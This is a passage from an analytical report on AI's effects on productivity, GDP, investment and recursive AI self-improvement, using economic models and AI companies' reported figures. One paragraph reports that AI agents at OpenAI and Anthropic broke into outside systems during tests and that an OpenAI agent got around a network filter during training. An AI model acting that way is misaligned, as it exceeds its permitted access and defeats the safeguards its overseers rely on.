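There is less evidence on public agencies, and it comes mostly from their own staff. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and users estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. Developers' mistaken estimates of their own speed are a good reason to treat that figure with caution. An evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found time savings on writing and summarising, but no robust evidence that the department became more productive.

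More recently, EconoTimes reported that a British department had saved money with Consult, a tool that sorts the public's responses to government consultations. The department's own figures cannot show whether its decisions improved or reached citizens sooner. Both would need to be measured before calling the department transformed.

### Slow rules and fast models

Lawmakers move much more slowly than AI companies. The European Union postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and audits under an Illinois law begin in 2028. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety that nobody can enforce in court. The lead on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, changed about every seven weeks. At that rate, it would change about 22 times in the three years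 before Rule 707 could take effect.

That comparison slightly exaggerates the problem, because a good rule doesn't need rewriting for every model. The tests in the revised Rule 707 are whether a system's methods are reliable and whether someone can explain them, and these apply to old and new models alike. Rules that name particular techniques or tools would become outdated much faster.

AI companies can act far more quickly when they choose to. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and Anthropic reported that it had paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, after both companies' agents had broken into outside systems during tests. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. On 20 September another of its agents got around a network filter during training, and the company then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use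 for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported in late September that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. These pauses slowed development, but the companies alone decided to make them, and OpenAI's August pause did not prevent the September incident.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google wrote that legal systems and democracies "weren't built to absorb AI at the rate it's advancing", Axios reported. Bloomberg Law, however, sees a benefit in the delay to Rule 707, since waiting may show whether the problem is big enough to need a rule. The committee's experience partly supports this, because public comment exposed a badly chosen term before it became law. But if the civil-liberties lawyers are right, waiting harms defendants, because courts may convict them on evidence whose reliability nobody has tested.

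Delay is useful when someone spends the time checking. A judge who reads a complaint closely can dismiss a weak claim or catch an invented case. A worker who waits 59.6 weeks for a tribunal gets no such benefit, because for most of that time the claim sits in a queue while witnesses forget what happened or change jobs. More judges would shorten the queue without making the checking less careful. Only Congress can add permanent judgeships to the US federal courts, and the number has grown only modestly for decades.

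## Productivity, investment and growth in the national economy

Economists look for the benefits of a new technology mainly in labour productivity. Faster coding and better-chosen experiments should eventually raise it, and in an economic singularity its growth rate would keep rising. So far, AI has had a much clearer effect on company spending than on productivity. That spending also raises gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, so growth that comes from building AI is easily mistaken for a benefit of using it.

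### The Federal Reserve staff paper

Carollo and colleagues, the Fed economists who found small effects on jobs, published their assessment of the whole US economy on 12 November 2026. They conclude that AI has sharply raised investment and the prices of some goods, but has had little effect on productivity. They attribute the faster productivity growth of recent years mostly to factors that predate generative AI. They finished most of the analysis in June, so the paper is weak evidence about the second half of the year. It represents the views of four staff economists, not those of the Fed.

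金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Federal Reserve paper, reports that companies planned more than $1 trillion of new data centres in 2025, up from nearly $300 billion in 2024. In the paper's middle scenario, annual investment related to data centres exceeds $880 billion by the end of 2027. These plans could be delayed, however, because some local governments have restricted construction over the demand for power and water, and the wait for certain gas turbines has grown from two years to more than five.

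This building boom has made some goods more expensive. Prices for a group of consumer goods including computers, software and audio equipment rose by almost 8% in the year to March 2026, after falling by about 3% a year over the previous three years. Data centres compete with consumers for memory chips, and software companies may be charging for new AI features. Carollo and colleagues say the effects were large enough to raise headline inflation. The pressure has continued since June, and in October smartphone prices rose at the fastest pace on record, according to *Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026).

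The Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, is more optimistic about AI than many of his colleagues. He said on 16 November that AI could speed up the discovery of ideas and keep growth well above its long-run average. Greater efficiency would also let the economy grow without more inflation. Carollo and colleagues likewise expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity, but they do not see them in the data yet. The Fed has to set interest rates in the meantime, and many of its officials have signalled support for raising them because inflation is accelerating.

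### Why so much spending adds so little to GDP

Statisticians calculate GDP as

$$Y=C+I+G+X-M,$$

where $C$ is consumer spending, $I$ investment, $G$ government purchases, $X$ exports and $M$ imports. When an American company installs a chip made in Taiwan, the purchase raises investment and imports by the same amount, so the direct effect on GDP is zero.

The Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, assumes that about 90% of spending on computers goes abroad, compared with about 10% of spending on construction. Suppose a company spends $80 million on computers and $20 million on a building for them. Imports then account for $72 million of the computer spending and $2 million of the construction spending, or $74 million in total, so only $26 million of the $100 million adds to American GDP.

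Furman estimates that spending on data centres and their equipment had risen to 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend by the third quarter of 2026, and that about one percentage point of this went on imports. When he simulated the wider effects using the Fed's model of the economy, the building boom alone raised GDP by about 0.3%. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, which encourages shareholders to spend more, brought the total to about 0.6%. Carollo and colleagues put the import share lower, at about half, which would roughly double the direct effect but still leave it small compared with the sums in the headlines.

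Some widely repeated figures do not deduct imports or are wrongly described. An earlier estimate by Furman attributed about 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025 to data centres and related investment, but Mint points out that such calculations do not deduct imported chips. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* reports that AI-related investment accounted for about 20% of GDP over a year. That can't be right, because Furman puts the whole buildout at about 2.5% of GDP. The figure is probably a share of GDP growth.

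Estimates that allow for imports still differ. Capital Economics, a research firm, estimates that AI investment added about 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, use a broader definition that includes all software and power facilities. By their method, AI contributed about 0.73 points in the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1%, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). The contribution would have been nearly 1.2 points without subtracting imported computers and parts. Soto and colleagues warn that these results depend on strong assumptions about which purchases count as AI.

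Most of the work of building a data centre takes place inside the country, so it counts towards GDP straight away, whether or not the finished centre ever earns a profit. Construction can also crowd out other projects by pushing up interest rates and the cost of labour and materials. Furman reports that spending on other non-residential construction, excluding power, fell by 13% in a year after adjusting for costs, and that spending on factories fell by 22%. AI probably caused only part of this decline, but counting new data centres without subtracting the projects they displaced would overstate their contribution. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) describes weaker housing investment as offsetting the data-centre boom for now.

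### The revenue needed to pay for it

Revenue is better evidence than investment that AI is useful, because customers are paying for it. Carollo and colleagues report that the companies producing AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. But when a business buys AI, statisticians subtract the cost from that business's contribution to GDP. The purchase raises GDP only if the AI company's contribution rises by more than the customer's falls, for example because the customer produces more.

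AI revenue would have to keep growing rapidly to justify current spending plans. Capital Economics expects Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and similar companies to spend about $800 billion this year and $1 trillion in 2027. Morgan Stanley, which also counts newer cloud companies, forecasts $1.66 trillion for 2027. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told CBS News that the spending his firm expects would require the major AI companies to bring in about $2 trillion in revenue by the early 2030s, which he considers very unlikely. That revenue would equal about 6% of current US GDP, although some of it would come from customers abroad.

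If investors lose patience, the direct damage to US growth should be modest, because a fall in orders for imported chips mostly hurts producers abroad. The reliance on imports is also why the boom has added so little to growth. In Furman's simulation, an end to the boom and the loss of the AI stock gains would reduce US growth by about half a percentage point in the first year, well short of a recession.

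### Whether productivity has accelerated

Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* in early 2026 that the benefits of AI had begun to arrive. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, he estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade. Officials had just reduced their count of new jobs by about 403,000 while output still seemed strong, so output per worker appeared to have risen. The Decoder notes that he co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

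Later figures are less favourable to him. He used economic growth of 3.7% for the last quarter of 2025, but the official estimate published on 20 February was 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first put productivity growth in that quarter at 2.8%, but the Bureau later cut the figure to 1.8%, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. The Bureau's latest figure for productivity growth in 2025 as a whole is 2.3%, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*.

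US labour productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, the newest figure available, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Growth over longer periods is more informative than one strong quarter, since quarterly estimates can change. The Bureau also revised its estimate for the second quarter from 1.4% to 2.1%.

| Period | Productivity growth per year |
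|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity has clearly grown faster since 2019 than it did before. But growth in the latest year was no faster than the average since 2019, a period that began three years before ChatGPT. Growth also slowed after 2024, while more firms were adopting AI. These figures support Carollo and colleagues' reading, and the newest figures are from after the June analysis.

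Several other factors may explain the stronger figures. Tighter immigration policy and a fall in temporary employment removed many workers from less productive jobs, which raises average productivity even if nobody works more efficiently. Tariffs may have made companies hesitant to hire. Mint also cites San Francisco Fed research that found underlying productivity gains were close to zero once the effect of the investment boom was excluded.

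Part of the earlier pickup could still come from older kinds of AI. In *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?*, the *Financial Times* columnist Soumaya Keynes describes a study by Jonathan Haskel and others that takes 2017 as its starting point, the year researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They estimate that making and using software contributed up to half of the rise in productivity growth between 2012–2017 and 2017–2024. Most software is not AI, so this is an upper limit on AI's share, which is probably much smaller.

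A rough calculation gives a sense of how large the effect of generative AI could be. Mint reports that the share of working hours involving it rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025, and that workplace studies typically find productivity gains of 15 to 30% where people use it. Multiplying the increase of 1.6 percentage points by those gains gives

$$0.016\times0.15\approx0.24\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.016\times0.30\approx0.48\%,$$

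which matches Mint's estimate that AI added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to annual growth. Mint considers this too generous, because it assumes that people put all the time they save to good use. An effect of this size would be worth having, but the official figures could easily hide it, since revisions alone are often larger.

### Evidence from particular industries

If AI is causing faster productivity growth, the industries that benefit most from it should be speeding up most. According to Keynes, economists at the St. Louis Fed asked workers how much time AI saved them, then compared the answers with each industry's productivity growth since ChatGPT's release. They measured growth against the industry's 2015 to 2019 trend, so that industries that had always grown quickly would not distort the result. By the second quarter of 2025, productivity growth had increased more in industries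 where workers reported larger time savings. Keynes adds that the correlation seems slightly stronger with third-quarter data.

That is some of the best evidence for Brynjolfsson's view, though it has clear limits. Workers may misjudge how much time they save, as the programmers in METR's first trial did. The pandemic also changed office industries between 2019 and 2022 in ways that an older trend can't capture. The McKinsey adviser Tera Allas found no evidence of unusually high productivity growth in British industries that had adopted AI.

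Soto and colleagues sorted American industries into three groups by AI exposure. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes information, finance and professional services, but the trends in all three groups have stayed fairly consistent. The researchers suggest that a widening gap between the groups would be an early sign of an effect from AI. Their groups are much broader than the St. Louis industries, so gains in only a few of those industries could go unnoticed.

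The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker in that sector, one of those industries, rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. The sector's growth has averaged 7.7% since 2010, so the latest figure is about six percentage points above average. The sector employs only 1.8% of workers, but on the blog's figures each produces about four times the national average, so together they account for roughly 7% of output. Six extra points there would add about 0.4 points to national productivity growth. The true contribution is probably smaller, because inflation-adjusted figures exaggerate the size of a sector whose prices have been falling.

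The sector also includes data centres, which produce a lot with few staff. Renting out more computers raises output per worker even if no employee uses AI to work faster. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to examine publishing, broadcasting and telecommunications separately from data centres.

### Two forecasts from one formula

Economists' disagreement about AI's future effect on productivity is easier to specify than their disagreement about its present effect. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by 0.66% over ten years, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel forecast 6.8%. TFP is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain. Both forecasts use the same formula, which follows from a simple argument about costs.

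Suppose that producing the economy's output involves many tasks, and that task $i$ accounts for a share $s_i$ of the total cost. If AI cuts the cost of that task by a small fraction $k_i$, and wages and other input prices stay the same, the cost of producing everything falls by $s_i k_i$. Making the same output with fewer inputs is what a rise in TFP means. Adding up the tasks gives

$$\frac{\Delta \mathrm{TFP}}{\mathrm{TFP}}\approx\sum_i s_i k_i=S\,\bar{k},$$

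where $S$ is the combined share of the tasks affected and $\bar{k}$ is the average cost saving on them. Economists know this result as Hulten's theorem.

To estimate $S$, the forecasters multiply the share of GDP that comes from exposed tasks by the fraction of those tasks that companies could profitably automate. To estimate $\bar{k}$, they multiply the saving in labour costs by labour's share of total costs, because AI saves labour but companies still have to pay for buildings and equipment. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* gives both sets of inputs. The last column below shows how Acemoglu's forecast changes if only the input in that row is replaced with Aghion and Bunel's value.

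| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's forecast with this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | About 10 | |

The two forecasts differ mainly in the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, and much less in the average saving on those tasks. Combining the first two inputs gives an affected share of 4.6% in Acemoglu's forecast and 30% in the other, a ratio of 6.5. The average savings are 14% and 23%, a ratio of 1.6.

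Acemoglu's estimate of AI's reach already looks too low. He expected AI to affect 4.6% of tasks within a decade, but by mid-2025 Americans were using generative AI in 5.7% of their working hours. Hours and tasks are different measures, but the comparison still counts against his estimate. If AI cut the cost of the work done in those hours by 15 to 30%, the formula with his labour share would give a TFP gain of about 0.5 to 0.9%, roughly his ten-year total.

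However, companies have not reported gains of that size. Klement's *High hopes* describes a survey of more than 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, who reported an average productivity gain of about 0.3% over three years. AI may be affecting more work than Acemoglu expected but saving less on it, or companies may not yet be using the time it frees.

Even Aghion and Bunel forecast that AI will add only about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth, which would raise a 2% rate to 2.7%. Neither forecast could predict an economic singularity, because the formula includes only savings on existing tasks. If AI continually speeds up the discovery of new products and methods, as Warsh hopes, the formula will leave out most of its effect.

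### Weak links

The formula also assumes small changes. When one task becomes much cheaper, its share of total costs shrinks, so each further improvement matters less. The Stanford economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti model this with "weak links", where the tasks that improve least hold back the rest. CNA's *Fed's Warsh to take stock of AI revolution* reports that Jones now works with Anthropic's internal think tank.

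With two equally important tasks performed at levels $x_1$ and $x_2$, output is

$$Y=\left[\tfrac12x_1^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}+\tfrac12x_2^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}.$$

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of the other. If $\sigma=0.5$, both inner exponents equal $-1$ and output becomes the harmonic mean of the two tasks,

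$$Y=\frac{2}{1/x_1+1/x_2}.$$

Suppose both tasks start at 1, so output is also 1. If AI improves the first task tenfold and the second doesn't change, output rises to $2/(0.1+1)\approx1.82$, a gain of 82%. A second tenfold improvement adds only another 9%. Even an infinite improvement would only double the original output, to $2/(0+1)=2$. Demirer and colleagues used the same kind of formula to explain why a large increase in new code led to so few extra releases.

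This example keeps the second task at its original level, which is too pessimistic if people can switch tasks. Suppose half the workforce starts on each task and everyone can do either. When the first task becomes ten times easier, some people can move to the second, and with the best division of labour output rises by 131% instead of 82%. If the first task needed no labour at all, everyone could move to the second and output would quadruple. But a programmer can't become a surgeon or an electrician overnight, so the lower numbers are more realistic in the short run.

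The limit on output would disappear if AI could also improve the second task without limit, or if people found a way to do without that task or replace it with more of the first. In the model, such replacement corresponds to $\sigma$ of 1 or more. At $\sigma=1$, a tenfold improvement in one task raises output by a factor of $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$, and further improvements keep raising it.

In the model, small effects today are also compatible with large effects later. Suppose that AI could do a share $a$ of all tasks at no cost, that $\sigma$ stayed at 0.5 and that people doing the remaining tasks got no extra help. Output could then rise by a factor of up to $1/(1-a)$, which is 2 when AI can do half the tasks, 10 when it can do 90% and 100 when it can do 99%. If everyone could move freely to the remaining tasks, the factor would be $1/(1-a)^2$, or 4 when AI can do half. Most of the gain comes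 from automating the last few tasks, so slow growth in the early stages would be weak evidence about growth once AI can do nearly all of them. How close AI can get to doing everything depends largely on physical work and on decisions that people want other people to make, and office software provides little evidence about either.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson developed another explanation for weak early results with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. When a company adopts a major technology, its staff spend time redesigning their work and learning new skills. Statisticians count those hours as labour but mostly don't count the redesigned process as output. Measured productivity therefore dips at first. It recovers later, when the company benefits from the investment, so a graph of it looks like a J.

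Suppose a company's staff normally produce 100 units in 100 hours. In their first year with AI, they spend 5 of those hours redesigning their work and produce only 95 units, so measured productivity falls by 5%. The next year, they spend all 100 hours on production and make 110 units. Measured productivity rises by almost 16%, although the company is only 10% more efficient than before it adopted AI. The J-curve can therefore exaggerate later gains as well as hide early ones.

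It's a reasonable theory, but it could excuse any disappointing figure. Anyone can say that the rewards are still on their way. Some simple arithmetic limits how much it can explain. Let $h$ be the unmeasured investment as a share of output. If its value stays small, then

$$g_{\text{measured}}\approx g_{\text{true}}-\Delta h,$$

where $g$ is the annual growth rate and $\Delta h$ is the change in $h$ over the year. Hidden investment lowers measured growth only while it is rising relative to output. If it settles at 2% of output, however large that sounds, growth is measured correctly again. To hide one percentage point of growth every year for five years, it would have to rise by about 5% of GDP, or $1.7 trillion a year at today's prices. That is twice the current spending on data centres, which can't count towards the total because official figures already include it.

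Brynjolfsson's version is testable because he says the economy is now moving from the investment phase to the "harvest phase". If he is right, productivity growth should have begun to rise, but so far it has fallen from its 2024 rate. There was also no obvious dip in the years before, when his version predicts one. Other changes in the economy could have masked both the dip and the rise, so the national figures are evidence against his version but not conclusive.

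Records from individual companies would allow a better test. Researchers could measure how many hours each company spends on training and reorganisation when it adopts AI, and compare its productivity with that of similar companies that adopt later. The J-curve predicts that the companies investing the most hours will fall behind at first and then overtake the others. A company that only buys chatbot subscriptions should show little initial loss or later gain. Researchers should decide in advance how long to wait for gains to appear, because otherwise they could explain missing gains by saying that the investment phase hasn't ended.

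The surveyed executives expected AI to raise their companies' productivity by 1.4% over the following three years, nearly five times the gain they reported for the previous three. Researchers could therefore check in early 2029 whether companies that reorganised heavily in 2025 and 2026 have raised productivity by at least 1.4% more than other companies. If they haven't, the J-curve will no longer be a good explanation for their missing gains.

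A more radical objection is that official statistics may never capture the change. The Nobel laureate Michael Spence thinks the transformation may barely show up in them, according to *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026). The concern is partly justified. Soto and colleagues explain that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so a firm that uses AI to give the same advice at a lower price can appear to produce less. But people who make this argument still need to name and measure something else that should change, such as how long patients wait for a diagnosis or how much a household pays for legal help.

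## Whether AI research done by AI feeds on itself

National statistics would not show an acceleration inside a few laboratories, so we look for one in AI research itself. AI systems help researchers find better ways to build AI, the improved systems do more of the next round of research, and the cycle repeats. This is recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion.

A feedback loop in AI research proves little by itself. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that most technologies feed back into their own development in some way. A singularity would need a stronger loop, in which each round of progress helps the next more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of the remaining problems.

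### The standard equation

Most recent models of the loop start from an equation that Chad Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general. Leaving out a constant, it is

$$\frac{\dot A}{A}=A^{-\beta}R^{\lambda}.$$

Here $A$ is the level of AI technology, for example the useful work a system does per unit of computing power, $\dot A/A$ is its growth rate, and $R$ is research effort. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that researchers can make only once. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps. Economists usually assume it is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

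If only people do research and their number stays the same, growth slows as $A$ rises. AI changes this because better AI is also more research effort. When $A$ doubles, the same computers can do twice as much research. If AI does all the research, $R$ grows in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate becomes proportional to

$$A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

Growth therefore speeds up when $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$ and slows down when $\lambda$ is smaller. Each doubling of $A$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda-\beta}$. As an invented example, suppose that $\beta=0.5$ and that the first doubling takes a year.

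| $\lambda$ | Change in growth rate with each doubling | Time for the first ten doublings | Time for the eleventh doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +7% | 7.5 years | 6 months |
| 0.5 | None | 10 years | 1 year |
| 0.4 | −7% | 13.9 years | 2 years |

Whether progress speeds up or fades depends on a small difference in $\lambda$, but the result takes years to become obvious. Even in the top row, the technology has to improve about a thousandfold before its growth rate doubles.

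Nobody knows the real exponents well. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) borrow central estimates of $\lambda=1.40$ and $\beta=1.01$ from Chan and colleagues, but stress that these are only for illustration. With those values, each doubling would raise the growth rate by 31%. But a $\lambda$ above 1 would mean that doubling the effort more than doubles the pace, contrary to the usual assumption. Tadepalli collects other estimates of the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, which must exceed 1 for growth to speed up. The central values run from about 0.8, for computer chess, to as much as 4, and several of the ranges include 1.

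### Limited computing power

In this equation, the loop can continue with a fixed stock of computers, because better software gets more research out of the same machines. But a laboratory needs computers for experiments as well as for running its AI researchers. In an afternoon, an agent may generate a hundred ideas for improving training, but the laboratory may still have to wait for enough chips to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on the final training of released models.

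The effect on the equation can be large. Suppose that research effort depends on both AI labour and experiments, with exponents of 0.8 and 0.2, and that the number of experiments cannot grow. Doubling $A$ then raises effort by a factor of only $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.74. With $\lambda=0.6$, the exponent that has to beat $\beta$ falls to

$$0.8\times0.6=0.48,$$

which is just below 0.5. The acceleration in the top row of the table turns into a slowdown. If AI labour is a poor substitute for experiments, as in the model of weak links, the slowdown is worse.

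One reply is that more efficient training also reduces the computing each experiment needs, so a laboratory with the same chips could run more of them. This would help less if each new generation of models needed larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well AI laboratories can substitute labour for the computing used in experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

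Training the next model may be another bottleneck. Gundlach and colleagues, whom Tadepalli cites, accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training, and a factor of only about 2.6 came from changes that would have worked at any scale. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might therefore invent methods they couldn't use much. However, human researchers may have found so many large-scale methods because their companies kept buying more computers, and AI working under tighter limits might find different ones.

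In practice, the supply of chips is growing by about 3.3 times a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use. Better AI also brings in revenue, which pays for more chips. This second feedback loop runs through customers, factories and power stations, so it is slower than the software loop and depends on companies continuing to find AI worth paying for.

### Faster growth and infinite growth

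With $\lambda=0.6$, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before, so infinitely many later doublings would fit into 15 years. The curve would then become vertical, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population and got a singularity on 13 November 2026. That date has passed without the population becoming infinite. Such a curve can fit well for a long time, but actual growth has to fall below it before the singularity.

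In August 2026 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord showed that growth can keep speeding up without ever approaching such a date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces part of the confusion to the standard equation, which allows only powers of $A$. With powers, any growth faster than an exponential becomes infinite in finite time. If instead

$$\dot A=A\log A,$$

the growth rate keeps rising, but $A$ is finite at every date. This could happen if, for example, each AI researcher's contribution grew with the logarithm of the total number of researchers.

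Ord's more important argument is that each round of AI improving AI takes time, which he calls the generation time. In a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Running twice as fast, they double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, but only because the generation time shrinks towards zero. If designing, training and testing a new system always took at least three months, at most 60 rounds would fit into 15 years, and 60 finite gains, however large, add up to a finite total.

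A generation time near zero seems very unlikely. New chip-making equipment can take decades to develop, and a better method of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, takes months. An agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but those gains should soon run out unless the model itself changes. Li and colleagues reach a similar result with a different kind of mathematical model, in which any fixed delay before an improvement comes into use prevents infinite growth, even when $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$.

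Ord finds it plausible that progress would speed up as AI took over from people, settle at a much faster but steady rate once the loop couldn't get any shorter, and then level off. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be accelerating, but the curve would never become vertical, even if the pattern continued forever.

The process could still be dangerous even if no quantity becomes infinite. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress. People could lose control at that pace. Conversely, METR's time horizon would become infinite for a model that never failed at the kinds of task METR tests, even if the model was bad at everything else.

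### What Anthropic measures

The best-known evidence on whether AI research done by AI feeds on itself comes from AI companies. Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it does the work under human supervision. According to Tadepalli, the company sorted its model research into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and published the totals without the task list or individual ratings, so outsiders cannot repeat the exercise.

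The rise is steep enough that errors in the ratings probably can't explain all of it. But a share of tasks is not a gain in speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and staff moved all the time they saved to the other 74%, they would finish projects

$$\frac{1}{0.74}\approx1.35$$

times as fast. The supervision that Claude still needs would lower this figure, and its help with the remaining tasks would raise it.

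Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The company measured that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. On fully autonomous self-improvement, the report says "We are not there yet". The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic too.

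Writing code is also only one part of AI research, and choosing what to try may matter more. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its own researchers. Models released in 2025 did better than the researchers 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, did so 64% of the time. If the result holds outside Anthropic's own test, it weakens the argument that people will stay in charge of AI research because they have better judgment about what to try.

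### What OpenAI measures

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built the "automated research intern" it had promised a year earlier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) observes that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

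Much of the evidence is about how heavily staff use agents. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. The median researcher who used coding agents spent more than $600 a day on tokens, and the top tenth spent more than $7,000.

These figures show that people are using the agents. They are much weaker evidence about results, because an agent-workday counts the time an agent runs. An agent that spends all night on a failed experiment adds as much to the total as one that spends the night finding a better training method. Li and colleagues make the same objection in terms of the equation, noting that the figures estimate neither $R$ nor $\lambda/\beta$. Researchers also got more computing power over the same period, which would have increased their output even without the agents.

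The rate of human intervention gives a better idea of how much the agents can do alone. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Agents that need help are still useful, but helping them takes up researchers' time, which the self-improvement loop is meant to free.

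### Whether progress has become faster

Faster improvement in the models themselves would be better evidence for the feedback loop. Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, but Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. The speedup began about ten months before Anthropic released Claude Code, so AI agents are very unlikely to have caused it. If agents are noticeably speeding up progress, the index should accelerate again after 2025.

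Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI, according to the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report it published with that model in September 2026. The company might have wanted to find a large effect to impress investors, or a small one to avoid stricter safety measures, so its motives are little help in judging the result.

Doubling overall progress is also a demanding test. In the spring, Anthropic staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and the company said that doubling progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40 times. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research doubts that staff were really four times as productive, and estimates that making research labour about 5 times as fast would be enough to double progress.

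The gap between 5 and 40 looks enormous, but it can come from a fairly small disagreement about how research works. Suppose that a share $p$ of the time a project takes is work that AI can speed up by a factor $u$, and that the rest is waiting for experiments. The project then goes

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/u}$$

times as fast. If $p$ is 51%, $u$ has to be 40 to double the speed. If $p$ is 63%, a $u$ of 5 is enough. In either case, a true fourfold gain in productivity would already make progress 1.6 to 1.9 times as fast, and a twofold gain would make it 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic's finding of no doubling is therefore compatible with a substantial effect.

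It is also roughly compatible with METR's estimate that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, since METR's range extended down to 1.3. Even the full doubling would not show that the loop sustains itself, because a useful new tool could double a laboratory's pace once and leave it there. If the loop were self-sustaining, the pace would keep rising because of AI, without a matching rise in chips or staff. A few months of noisy scores can't show that, and the training pauses of the summer and autumn make this year's figures harder to interpret.

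### Research that people outside the project judged

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the companies' own data show no explosion. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, while its scores on other tests kept climbing. He later made a similar point about work inside OpenAI and Google when he criticized METR's time horizons. Like the optimists, Naam relies on tasks the companies chose, and scores on a test made of a company's hardest problems could stay flat for a while before improving suddenly. But if agents were already transforming research, the improvement should appear first on those tasks.

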